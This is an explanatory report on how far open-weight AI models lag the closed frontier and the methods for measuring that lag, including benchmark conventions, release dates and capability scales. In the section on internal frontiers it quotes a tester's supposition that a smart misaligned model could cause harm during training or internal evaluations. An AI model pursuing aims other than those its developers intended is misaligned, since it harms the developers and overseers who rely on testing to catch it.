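# How Far Open-Weight and Rival AI Models Trail the Closed Frontier, and How the Lag Is Measured

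## What it means for one AI model to be months behind another

The most capable AI systems have mostly been closed models, which people can use only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Other developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their trained parameters, or weights, are published. These are the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Open-weight models have tended to match the scores of the best closed models some months later, and this delay is called the lag.

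Estimates of how far the leading open-weight models of 2026 trail the frontier range from about three to eight months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind on 3 December. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to late May. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and placed it about eight months behind.

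Some of the disagreement among these figures is real, because they describe different models at different times, but much of it comes from how the lag is defined and measured. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old closed models on the tests DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, but it matched an eight-month-old closed model on CAISI's tests. Epoch AI's estimate of four months becomes six under a stricter rule for when an open-weight model has caught up.

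### The basic terms

A model is "open-weight", as this report uses the term, once people can download its weights, whatever the licence. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the model was closed until the weights came out. "Open source" is a stricter term, because the Open Source Initiative's definition also asks for the data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with that recipe, so few of the models that people call open source meet the definition.

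A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and the score is often the percentage of tasks solved. In CAISI's PortBench, for example, a model has to rewrite command-line programs in a different programming language. The frontier is the best score that any model included in the comparison has reached up to a given date, so it can never fall. On a chart, it stays flat until a model with a higher score comes out, then jumps to that score.

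One common problem with benchmarks is saturation, when the best models score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. CAISI gave four models the problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, PUMaC, and all four scored between 93% and 96%, with DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 tied for the top score. Anyone who measured the lag between those two on the contest alone would find none, but on PortBench DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

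The other is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. The model's score may then reflect memory more than ability. Some evaluators therefore use private benchmarks, such as PortBench, whose questions they do not publish.

### Distance in points and distance in time

The rest of this section uses an invented example. Closed models score 50 in January, 60 in May and 70 in October, each a new record. In December a developer publishes the weights of a model that scores 62, the highest score of any open-weight model so far.

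The score gap is the difference between the leader's and follower's scores on the same date, which here is 70 minus 62, or 8 points. The lag is how much earlier the frontier reached the follower's score of 62. On a chart, the score gap is a vertical distance and the lag is a horizontal one. The horizontal comparison has a history outside AI. Sicherl (2011), in *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures*, calls it time distance and recommends it as a complement to the existing ways of comparing two series.

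How many months a score gap represents depends on how fast the frontier is moving. Between May and October the closed models in the example gained 2 points a month, so an 8-point gap represents four months of progress. If they had gained 1 point a month, the same gap would represent eight months. If the frontier speeds up while the lag in months stays the same, the score gap widens. A commentator comparing scores can then correctly report that open-weight models are falling behind, while another measuring the lag in months correctly reports that nothing has changed.

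Similar lags can also correspond to very different point gaps on different scales. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, and the best closed model by then was 9 points ahead, at 60. Raschka used a different index from the same firm, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points against 368 for the leader in December, a gap of 31 points and a lag of about three months.

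Some evaluations report a gap in scores but not a lag in months. One example is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest US models reached step 28.5. To convert that gap to months, a reader would need to know when the best closed models averaged 17 steps.

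### Three ways to count the same delay

In the example, the closed frontier stood at 60 until October and then jumped to 70, and no closed model ever scored 62. Dating when the frontier "reached" 62 therefore requires a convention. Three are in use, and the names below are labels for convenience.

| Convention | The count starts from | In the example | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-beaten | the latest frontier model that the follower equals or beats | May (score 60) | 7 months |
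| First-above | the first frontier model that equals or beats the follower | October (score 70) | 2 months |
| Interpolated | the point where a straight line between those two models crosses the follower's score | June (score 62) | about 6 months |

A score of 62 is two tenths of the way from 60 to 70. The two closed models came out five months apart, and two tenths of five months is one month, so the interpolated date for a score of 62 is one month after May, in June. The lag from June to December is six months.

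In general, let the follower have score S on date D. Let the last frontier model below it have score s₁ and date t₁, and let the next one, above it, have score s₂ and date t₂. Then:

- last-beaten lag = D − t₁
- first-above lag = D − t₂
- interpolated lag = D − t₁ − (t₂ − t₁) × (S − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁)

The first two differ by t₂ − t₁, the wait between two record-setting releases, and the interpolated lag falls in between. When the frontier moves in rare, large jumps, the choice of convention can affect the measured lag more than anything else, as it does here, but it hardly matters when the steps are small and frequent. If the follower exactly ties a frontier model, all three conventions give the same lag.

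The measured lag can vary slightly with the model used for comparison. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was "six to seven months" behind on Epoch AI's scale for cybersecurity skills. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above GPT-5.4, a March model with 157, and below two April models, GPT-5.5 with 162 and Claude Mythos Preview with 165. The lag is about seven months counting from March and about six counting from April.

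Raschka and yaroslavvb both use the first-above convention, which needs no assumptions: people outside the laboratories could first use a model that scored at least 62 in October. But it dates the follower by a model that may be far better. The last-beaten convention has the opposite problem, since it dates the follower by a model the follower has already surpassed. Interpolation avoids both problems but assumes that progress between releases was steady, which nobody outside the developer can check.

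Interpolation is also the least sensitive of the three to small changes in score. Suppose the open-weight model had scored 60 in December. The first-above lag would rise from 2 months to 7, because the May model would now equal it. At 59, the last-beaten lag would rise from 7 months to 11, reaching back to January. The interpolated lag would be 7 months at a score of 60 and about 7.4 at 59. This difference matters in practice because benchmark scores often carry an error of a point or two.

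All three conventions count only record-setting models. If a developer released a small, cheap closed model in November with a score of 55, the open-weight model would beat it, and mistakenly including that closed model would put the lag at one month.

The measured lag also depends on how the rule is worded. The last frontier model that the open-weight model beats dates from May, but the last day on which the frontier was no better than the open-weight model falls just before the October release, because the record of 60 stood until then. This second wording gives the first-above answer. Epoch AI describes its rule this way and adds an allowance for statistical error. It re-estimates all the scores many times from resampled data and treats a closed model as matched if the open-weight model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the runs. An open-weight model can therefore "catch up" with a closed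 model whose best estimate is somewhat higher. Without that allowance, the average lag is the six months mentioned above.

### Looking back and looking forward

The lag described so far is backward-looking, meaning how long ago the frontier reached the follower's present level. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level. In the example, it is the time from October until an open-weight model scores 70.

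Only the backward-looking lag can be measured today, because both of its dates are in the past. In December, the forward-looking lag has lasted two months so far, and its final length is unknown. If an open-weight model reaches 70 the following June, the delay at that level will be eight months, which is both the forward-looking lag as of October and the backward-looking lag as of June. At any given moment, the two lags are equal only if the follower keeps pace with the leader.

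The lag measured between existing models need not equal the time later open-weight models will take to catch up with the current frontier, and the difference matters most just after a large jump at the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI added that this result did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

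The Mythos Preview case also shows that people can disagree about when a forward-looking count ends. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Mythos Preview's developer, Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used as their threshold the ability to build sophisticated, end-to-end software exploits without human help. An open-weight model reached that threshold within about five months. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity scale, however, GLM-5.3 was still 5 points behind Mythos Preview in October, so by that measure the count had not ended. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of those scores rest on only a few tests, and a 5-point difference may not be meaningful.

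Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the shrinking backward-looking lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and projected, tongue in cheek, that the lag would reach zero in about six months, around 3 December 2026. When he repeated the analysis on 18 of the firm's benchmarks, the average lag was flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka counted a lag of 93 days using the firm's other index.

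### Why people want the number

The lag gives people who defend computer systems time to prepare. A closed model's developer can monitor use, ban users and withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights once they are public. AISI therefore describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same abilities circulate without the same safeguards. According to Fasano and colleagues, Anthropic used this window by restricting Mythos Preview to a programme for trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Such planning requires the forward-looking lag on cyber tasks, but the available figures are backward-looking, so a cautious planner would start from the shortest defensible estimate.

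Competition between countries and between companies is another reason. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), US policymakers and AI leaders had taken comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, until Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding in July. The joint British and American assessment of the same model's hacking skills, which reported the figures of 17 and 28.5 steps, came out six days after that article.

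Companies care about the lag because a close follower puts pressure on the leader's prices. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that bring in Anthropic's revenue. A buyer may not need to know the lag, only whether the cheaper model is good enough for the job. Mozilla, which puts the lag at about 4.4 months, thinks either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person under eight hours.

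The lag also affects how concentrated advanced AI will be. If open-weight models follow within a few months, no company keeps an ability to itself for long, but a lag of years lets a handful of firms decide who may use the best systems and on what terms. Mozilla is interested in the subject largely because it wants to stop one company from owning the technology, and one aim of Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* is to track how quickly frontier abilities become widely accessible. A model that anyone can download may still not be widely accessible, since the largest open-weight models need far more hardware than most people own. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

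## Deciding which models and which dates count

Every lag estimate starts from a list of closed models and a date for each. Estimators draw up that list differently, and their choices affect the result before they compare any scores. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the options below give lags of 84 to 153 days.

### Public, restricted and internal frontiers

Most published estimates measure the lag against a public frontier, meaning the closed models anyone can pay to use. Raschka looks for the first publicly available closed model to match an open-weight one, and CAISI compares the most capable publicly released American and Chinese models. Outsiders can test these models and know when they came out. They are also the only closed models that matter to a company choosing between an open-weight model and a paid service.

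Developers do not always sell their best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. On 7 April Anthropic opened the model to partners in its programme for defenders, but decided against a general release because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. Mythos Preview therefore belongs on an internal frontier from February and a restricted frontier from April, but not on the public one. To measure how long defenders had the model before attackers could download something similar, researchers have to count from 7 April.

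Anthropic has kept a restricted tier since then. Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions, Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. In those fields, the public configuration can score lower than the restricted one, even if both are released on the same day. UK AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models that had such safeguards off, but the versions on sale have them on. Their comparison therefore shows how far Kimi K3 trailed what American developers had built, which may be further than it trailed what ordinary customers could use.

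Under the first-above convention, adding a model to the frontier can lengthen the lag but not shorten it, because the new model can only give an earlier date for when the frontier first reached the follower's score. Leaving out restricted and internal models can therefore understate the lag.

The size of the effect depends on how good the follower is. Mythos Preview was a large jump. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put it about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills, and *Over eight months of progress in two* estimated that Anthropic had made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. Yet on CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro is about eight months behind whether or not Mythos Preview counts. Including Mythos Preview widens the score gap immediately, but it lengthens the lag only when followers reach scores that Mythos Preview reached before any public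 model did.

Epoch AI's general scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks, so a model also needs enough public benchmark results to receive a score and be counted. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may understate the true gap because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models. The requirement can also exclude trailing models. Epoch AI's table gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a release date of 24 April 2026 but no ECI score. Leaving out a model that would have ranked first among open-weight models makes the lag look longer than it is.

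Some people care most about the internal frontier. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already". A misaligned model is one whose aims differ from those its developer intended. If he is right, the day a model goes on sale matters little for that danger. The internal frontier also matters to anyone studying competition between laboratories, because a developer can use a model in its own research before releasing it to customers.

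### How long laboratories hold models back

Outsiders can seldom score an internal model, but they can estimate how long the leading developer holds its models before release and add that time to the public lag. If the developer holds every model for two months, its internal frontier is two months ahead of the public one, and the lag grows by two months.

Followers hold models back as well. If their internal models also count, then:

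internal lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

Equal holding times cancel out. This formula measures how far one laboratory's research trails another's. Adding only the leader's holding time instead gives how long the public waits for an ability that already exists inside a company.

There is little evidence on how long labs hold models before release. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* reports that OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and that it kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that models usually stay internal for "months". Mythos Preview reached its outside partners 42 days after its first internal use.

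These figures start from different events. GPT-4's seven months include time spent refining and testing the unfinished model after pretraining, the first, long stage of training. The 42 days for Mythos Preview start at its first internal use, so they exclude any time between the end of training and that point, and they end with a release to partners only.

The sources also disagree about where holding times are heading. Redwood Research thinks that companies now release models fairly soon after training and evaluation because competition has grown. AI Frontiers suggests that a developer may wait longer once a model can do the work of engineers and researchers, because it may gain more by using the model than by selling it to rivals. For a model released in 2026, adding a month or two to the public lag seems a reasonable guess, and an estimator should label it as one. Adding seven or ten months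 would assume that the delays for GPT-4 and o1 are typical of laboratories today.

### When a follower counts as released

A model can have three dates: its announcement, its launch as a service and the publication of its weights. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, but Epoch AI's table lists its release date as 16 April 2025, 117 days later. If someone measured the lag from o3's announcement to the publication of an open-weight model's weights, almost four months of it would come from using two different kinds of date.

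For open-weight models, the delay that usually matters is between the launch of the service and the release of the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, confirmed that they came out that day. Three months later, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* called the new model the company's most capable open-weight model to date, though its weights were not yet out. Moonshot released them on 4 November, 12 days after the service opened, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

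The date the weights were released is the right one for anything that requires having the model, such as running it on one's own machines. The launch date is better for judging what a developer can build, because the 11 days between the launch of Kimi K3's service and the release of its weights reflect Moonshot's release schedule rather than its skill. Axios in effect used the launch date when it declared on 17 July that America's lead was gone, ten days before anyone could download the model.

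One drawback of counting from the launch is that the weights may come late or never. Alibaba offers some of its Qwen models only as a service, so a Chinese developer's record of open releases does not guarantee that its next model will be open. Testing is also harder before the weights are out. UK AISI and CAISI, which published their results on Kimi K3 on 23 July, ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. An estimator can reasonably publish a provisional lag at launch but should not call it an open-weight lag until the weights are released.

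Which models count also depends, to a lesser extent, on their licences. Epoch AI's table separates open weights into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial releases. A business would have to exclude the non-commercial ones, but someone worried about misuse would count them all, since a licence won't deter a criminal. Many restrictions hardly matter for the lag. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, for example, only required very large commercial products to display the model's name.

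Kimi K3 can serve to combine the choice of frontier with the choice of date. By Raschka's count it was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Counting back 95 days from 27 July gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Suppose that Mythos Preview would have scored at least as high as Kimi K3 on the index Raschka used. The lag in days is then:

| Frontier | Count starts | To the service launch (16 July) | To the weights (27 July) |
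|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 23 April | 84 | 95 |
| Restricted | 7 April | 100 | 111 |
| Internal | 24 February | 142 | 153 |

The bottom row may overstate the lead, because the early version that Anthropic's staff had in February may have been weaker than the one partners received. Even without that row, the choice of frontier changes the lag by 16 days, and the choice of date changes it by 11.

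### Why the lag moves in a sawtooth

Raschka uses the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis because it keeps models from different years on a common scale. The tests in the firm's better-known Intelligence Index change between versions. He measures the lag at release by applying the first-above convention to each major open-weight model on the day its weights became public.

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, was the first public closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. The lag was 64 days on 4 November and had grown to 93 days by 3 December, although neither model's score had changed.

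In the previous section's notation, the lag on any day D is D − t₂, where t₂ is the release date of the first closed model to match the best open-weight one. While the same open-weight model remains the best, t₂ is fixed and the lag grows by one day every day. New closed models don't affect the lag. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on 3 December, widened the score gap, but the lag that day was 93 days and would have been the same without it. Amazon's open-weight Ergo, released on 1 December, didn't reduce the lag either, because it scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro.

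When a better open-weight model arrives, t₂ can jump forward and the lag drops. On a chart this produces a sawtooth of slow climbs and sudden falls. Suppose, for simplicity, that no other open-weight model took the lead between the two Kimi releases. The lag was 95 days on 27 July and would have climbed to 194 days by 3 November. It would have reached 195 the next day, but Kimi K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The fall of 131 days equals the time between the releases of the two matching closed models, GPT-5.5 on 23 April and Fable 5.1 on 1 September.

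A better open-weight model does not always reduce the lag. If one closed model raised the frontier score by a large amount, two successive open-weight models can both score between the old frontier score and the new one. That closed model is then the first to beat each of them, so under the first-above convention the lag keeps growing despite the improvement.

### The lag at release, today and on average

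The same simplified history gives three different answers, depending on which part of the sawtooth an estimator reports.

| Measure | Lag | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| At the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | How soon did an open-weight model match this level? |
| On 3 December | 93 days | How old is the level that people can download now? |
| Daily average, 27 July to 3 December | 129 days | How far behind were open-weight models on a typical day? |

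The average lag is the mean of the lags on each of the 130 days. Over the first 100 days, the lag rises from 95 to 194 days, with a mean of 144.5. Over the remaining 30, it rises from 64 to 93 days, with a mean of 78.5. Weighting the two means by their number of days gives an average of 129 days.

The lag at release does not depend on the date of measurement, which makes it useful for comparing developers or following a trend over several years. But it always measures the follower's lag when it is smallest. The two Kimi releases had an average lag at release of about 80 days, below the daily average of 129, because release-day figures leave out the wait for the next model. If new open-weight leaders arrived at regular intervals, the daily average would exceed the average lag at release by about half an interval.

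A buyer choosing a model this week needs the current lag, but it is an unreliable summary of the race because it can change sharply in a day. In this example, it was more than six months on 3 November and about two months the next day. The daily average smooths out such jumps, but it depends on the period chosen. Starting on 4 November instead of 27 July lowers it from 129 days to 78.5. Epoch AI's figure of four months is a daily average for 1 January to 28 May 2026, so the difference between it and Raschka's 93 days is not evidence that the lag shrank during the year.

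Anyone charting lags over several years also has to choose a date for each one. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, about 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models* assigns that gap to January, when it closed. Dating gaps by the closed model's release would bias the recent end of the chart, because a gap that opened recently has a known length only if it closed quickly. The lag would seem to shrink towards the present even if followers were no faster than before.

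Dating gaps by when they close can also produce odd-looking results. One reader asked how Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, could be ten months behind on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning benchmark. The reply was that the model was less than ten months behind overall, but it was the first open-weight model to pass a score that a closed model had passed ten months earlier. A release that passes several score levels at once can close an old gap and a recent one on the same day. Each point on a chart of these gaps therefore shows the age of one gap, which may be longer than the lag of the model that closed it.

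## Matching scores on single benchmarks

To measure the lag, an estimator has to choose a level of ability and compare when different models reached it. The simplest choice is the level of one well-known model. Epoch AI did this in a 2024 report that compared the training compute and benchmark scores of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. The report's lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open-weight model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, took about 16 months to match the first version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

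The lag varied widely from test to test. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives the report's range as roughly 5 to 22 months. Those figures are now out of date. Epoch AI put the lag on its combined scale at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates the closed models' lead on prominent benchmarks at less than a year.

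The 16-month lag and Raschka's figure of 71 days for the same Llama model at release can both be right, because they time different levels of performance. Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach GPT-4's level, while Raschka measured how long before Llama's release a closed model first reached Llama's own score. Seventy-one days before that release was 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released GPT-4o. By July 2024 Llama scored well above the original GPT-4 on some tests. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, Epoch AI measured 51% for Llama 3.1 405B and 33% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. A smaller open-weight model, Llama 3 70B, had scored 38% in April 2024, so on this test open-weight models may have caught up with GPT-4 three months before the 405B model appeared.

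Even the starting date for GPT-4 can depend on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and also found that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4. It counted from 13 June 2023 because that was the date of the earliest GPT-4 version still available that could take in enough text for the tasks. Llama was released a little over 13 months later, which makes the lag about three months shorter than Epoch AI's figure.

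### The threshold method

Timing one famous model gives one lag, and the choice of model decides what it is. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis published on LessWrong in 2026, instead collects about 110 lags from 17 benchmarks. The procedure has five steps:

1. Set thresholds on each benchmark, usually at 5%, 10%, 15% and so on.
2. For each threshold, find the first closed model to reach it and start a clock on that model's release date.
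3. Stop the clock on the release date of the first open-weight model to reach the same threshold. The time elapsed is one data point.
4. Throw out data points that probably have the wrong first model on either side, and repeats of the same pair of models on the same benchmark.
5. Plot each remaining lag at the open-weight model's release date and draw a smoothed curve through the points.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering, was the first model to cross several benchmark thresholds, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 130 days, or 4.3 months. R1 is also 130 days behind in Raschka's index.

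A pair of models contributes at most one data point on each benchmark. For example, if o1-preview and R1 are the first to cross three thresholds on one benchmark, they count once. Without this rule, a pair of models that both made large jumps would dominate the average because the jumps covered many thresholds.

The testing organisation METR measures the length of task, in minutes of human work, that a model completes about half the time, so its thresholds are in minutes rather than percentages. The analysis used smaller steps between thresholds on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-2, where several models had similar scores. A model that guesses on a test with four answer choices will score about 25%, so reaching a low threshold there is little evidence of ability.

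The smoothed curves end at a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. *SoK* (2026), a review of how well AI models find and exploit software flaws, matched scores on twelve security benchmarks and found a typical lag of about 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.

### Models that nobody tested

The method assumes that each benchmark has results for every important model, and few do. If the first closed model to reach a score is missing, the measured lag starts too late and comes out too short. A missing result for the first open-weight model to match that score makes the lag too long, because the match is dated too late.

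For each threshold, the analysis therefore assesses whether the recorded models would plausibly still have been first if the benchmark had tested all the relevant ones. It rejects the data point if a major missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made these judgements, and its reasons are public along with the data and code. The human authors then reviewed the results. The only changes they made were to accept some points the model had rejected, because they thought it had been a bit too conservative.

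These are guesses about scores that nobody measured, and another careful reviewer could guess differently. Because the reasons are public, a sceptic can at least rerun the analysis without the disputed points. A useful check would be to keep only the points that Claude accepted and see how far the curve moves.

Data on open-weight models is often sparse. One reader noted that METR had not tested a Chinese model since Kimi K2 in November 2025. The main data source for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of expert knowledge, had almost no open-weight Chinese models, so five were added by hand from public or self-reported results. Every open-weight first crossing on that benchmark comes from those additions.

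A missing benchmark result can affect the measured lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026, but the official ARC-AGI-2 results did not include it. A reader calculated that, with an official score of 40% or 52%, it would have matched closed models from November 2025, such as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, after about five months, and Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro after eight or nine months. One of the authors agreed, though some of those data points would depend on whether GLM-5.1, another open-weight model, would have matched the closed models sooner. The author had also expected V4 Pro to shorten the measured lag more than it had so far.

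CAISI had given V4 Pro a score of 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but the researchers were reluctant to use it because CAISI had run the test under different conditions. CAISI's scores for two closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, were about six points below their official scores. That difference is larger than the usual spacing between thresholds, so mixing the two sets of results could start or end a lag measurement at the wrong model.

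### Clocks that are still running

The method leaves out any threshold that no open-weight model has reached, because the lag hasn't ended, and this can exclude many thresholds at once. When OpenAI's o1 came out, it scored 20 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, and 29 points higher on MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems. With thresholds every 5 points, open-weight models had yet to reach four of them on the first test and five or six on the second.

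Leaving out thresholds that followers haven't yet reached can make them look closer than they are. Suppose a closed model crosses four thresholds in January. Open-weight models reach three of them after 4, 4 and 5 months, but still haven't reached the fourth by December. The three completed lags average 4.3 months. The fourth has already lasted 11 months, so the average for all four will be at least 6 months.

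On WeirdML, R1 did not match the closed reasoning models, though it arrived four months after o1-preview. An improved R1 in May 2025 also fell short, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 only roughly caught up with DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview, no open-weight model had reached the level of OpenAI's o1 models on this benchmark, so the lag at that level could not be calculated. On other benchmarks, the releases of o1-preview and R1 give a lag of 4.3 months.

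*How far behind are open models* dates each lag by the open-weight release, so that thresholds no open-weight model has crossed yet do not bias the recent end of the curve. This makes the recent end comparable with earlier years, but long lags appear late. In the example with four thresholds, the fourth is counted only when an open-weight model crosses it, perhaps the following spring, as a lag of more than a year. The curve rises then, although open-weight models had been stuck on that threshold since January. This may partly explain why the paper's curve is lowest around R1's release and rises afterwards. The thresholds R1 crossed count in January 2025, and those it missed count later, with longer lags.

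The analysis shows lags that have not yet ended as dashed arrows in its charts of individual benchmarks. Survival analysis could also include them in the average. Medical researchers use this method when a trial ends with some patients still alive, counting the time elapsed so far as a minimum instead of discarding it.

### What the spacing of thresholds does

Four of Epoch AI's results on GPQA Diamond show how much can depend on where a threshold falls.

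| Model | Access | Release date | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Closed | 4 March 2024 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | Closed | 13 May 2024 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 20 June 2024 | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | 23 July 2024 | 51% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the first closed model to reach the 50% threshold, and Llama was the first open-weight model to do so, 33 days later. If GPT-4o had scored one point more, the lag would be 71 days, and if Claude 3 Opus had scored two points more, it would be 141 days. If Llama had scored two points less, the lag would have lasted until a later open-weight model reached 50%.

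Finer thresholds make the result depend less on any single one. With a threshold at every percentage point, Llama's lag is 141 days at 48%, 71 days at 49% and 33 days at 50%. The 51% threshold pairs the same two models as the 50% threshold, so it is not counted separately. The three lags average 82 days, compared with 33 days from the 50% threshold alone.

The spacing between score thresholds matters less where scores rise quickly. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly, scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, so a 5-point gap between thresholds would amount to only about a month. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test, and moving a threshold by a point or two would probably barely change that estimate.

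Raschka matches each open-weight model's own score directly to a closed model's instead of using thresholds. Of 324 open-weight models, yaroslavvb does this for the 23 that beat every earlier one on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lags range from 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro against Claude Sonnet 4.6, to 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 against Claude 3 Opus.

On the same scores, direct matching under the first-above convention never gives a release a longer lag than the threshold method does. By the day a closed model first reached Llama's score of 51%, closed models had also reached every lower threshold, so the lags at those thresholds are at least as long as the direct-matching lag, which is 33 days here. Part of the difference between Raschka's figures and those of *How far behind are open models* would therefore remain even if both used identical data. Direct matching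 suits a buyer who wants to know how old a particular model's abilities are, and thresholds suit someone who wants to know how long closed models were the only ones at each level.

### Lucky first crossings

The first model to cross a threshold is often one that scored a little above its true ability. *How far behind are open models* calls this a winner's curse and warns that it could favour closed models, because most benchmarks include more closed models than open ones.

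Suppose a model would average 48% over many versions of a test, and a single measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard error of 3 points. The model has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. If three closed models of that ability are tested, the chance that at least one reaches 50% is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%. One open-weight model of the same ability still has a 25% chance. The first closed score of 50% will therefore tend to come too early and the first open-weight one too late, which makes the measured lag too long even though the models are equally good.

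Epoch AI runs GPQA Diamond 16 times for each model, and averaging 16 independent runs cuts the error from random variation between runs to a quarter. Averaging does not reduce the luck of which questions are on the test, because a model that happens to be strong on those topics will do well on every run. The paper does not correct its lags for the winner's curse, but it suggests that a more careful analysis could estimate the size of the effect with the framework behind the Epoch Capabilities Index.

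## Combining many benchmarks into one capability scale

Measuring the lag on each benchmark separately produces dozens of conflicting results. The alternative is to combine the scores into one scale and measure a single lag on it. A plain average won't work across several years, because models of different ages have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores.

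Filling the gaps would not help much, because most tests separate models only within a narrow range of ability. The original GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 would both score close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

If two models have taken one test in common, their scores on it can help estimate how each would do on tests that only the other took. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy test and 50% on a medium one, while model B scores 80% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. The medium test is the only basis for comparing them. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so on the medium test B's odds are 4 to 1 and A's are 1 to 1. If B's odds are four times A's on every test, A should score 20% on the hard test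 and B should score 94% on the easy one.

### Item response theory

Item response theory (IRT) applies this reasoning to many tests at once. It comes from educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had sat different exams. CAISI uses a simple version known as the one-parameter logistic model, in which each AI model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is:

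p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

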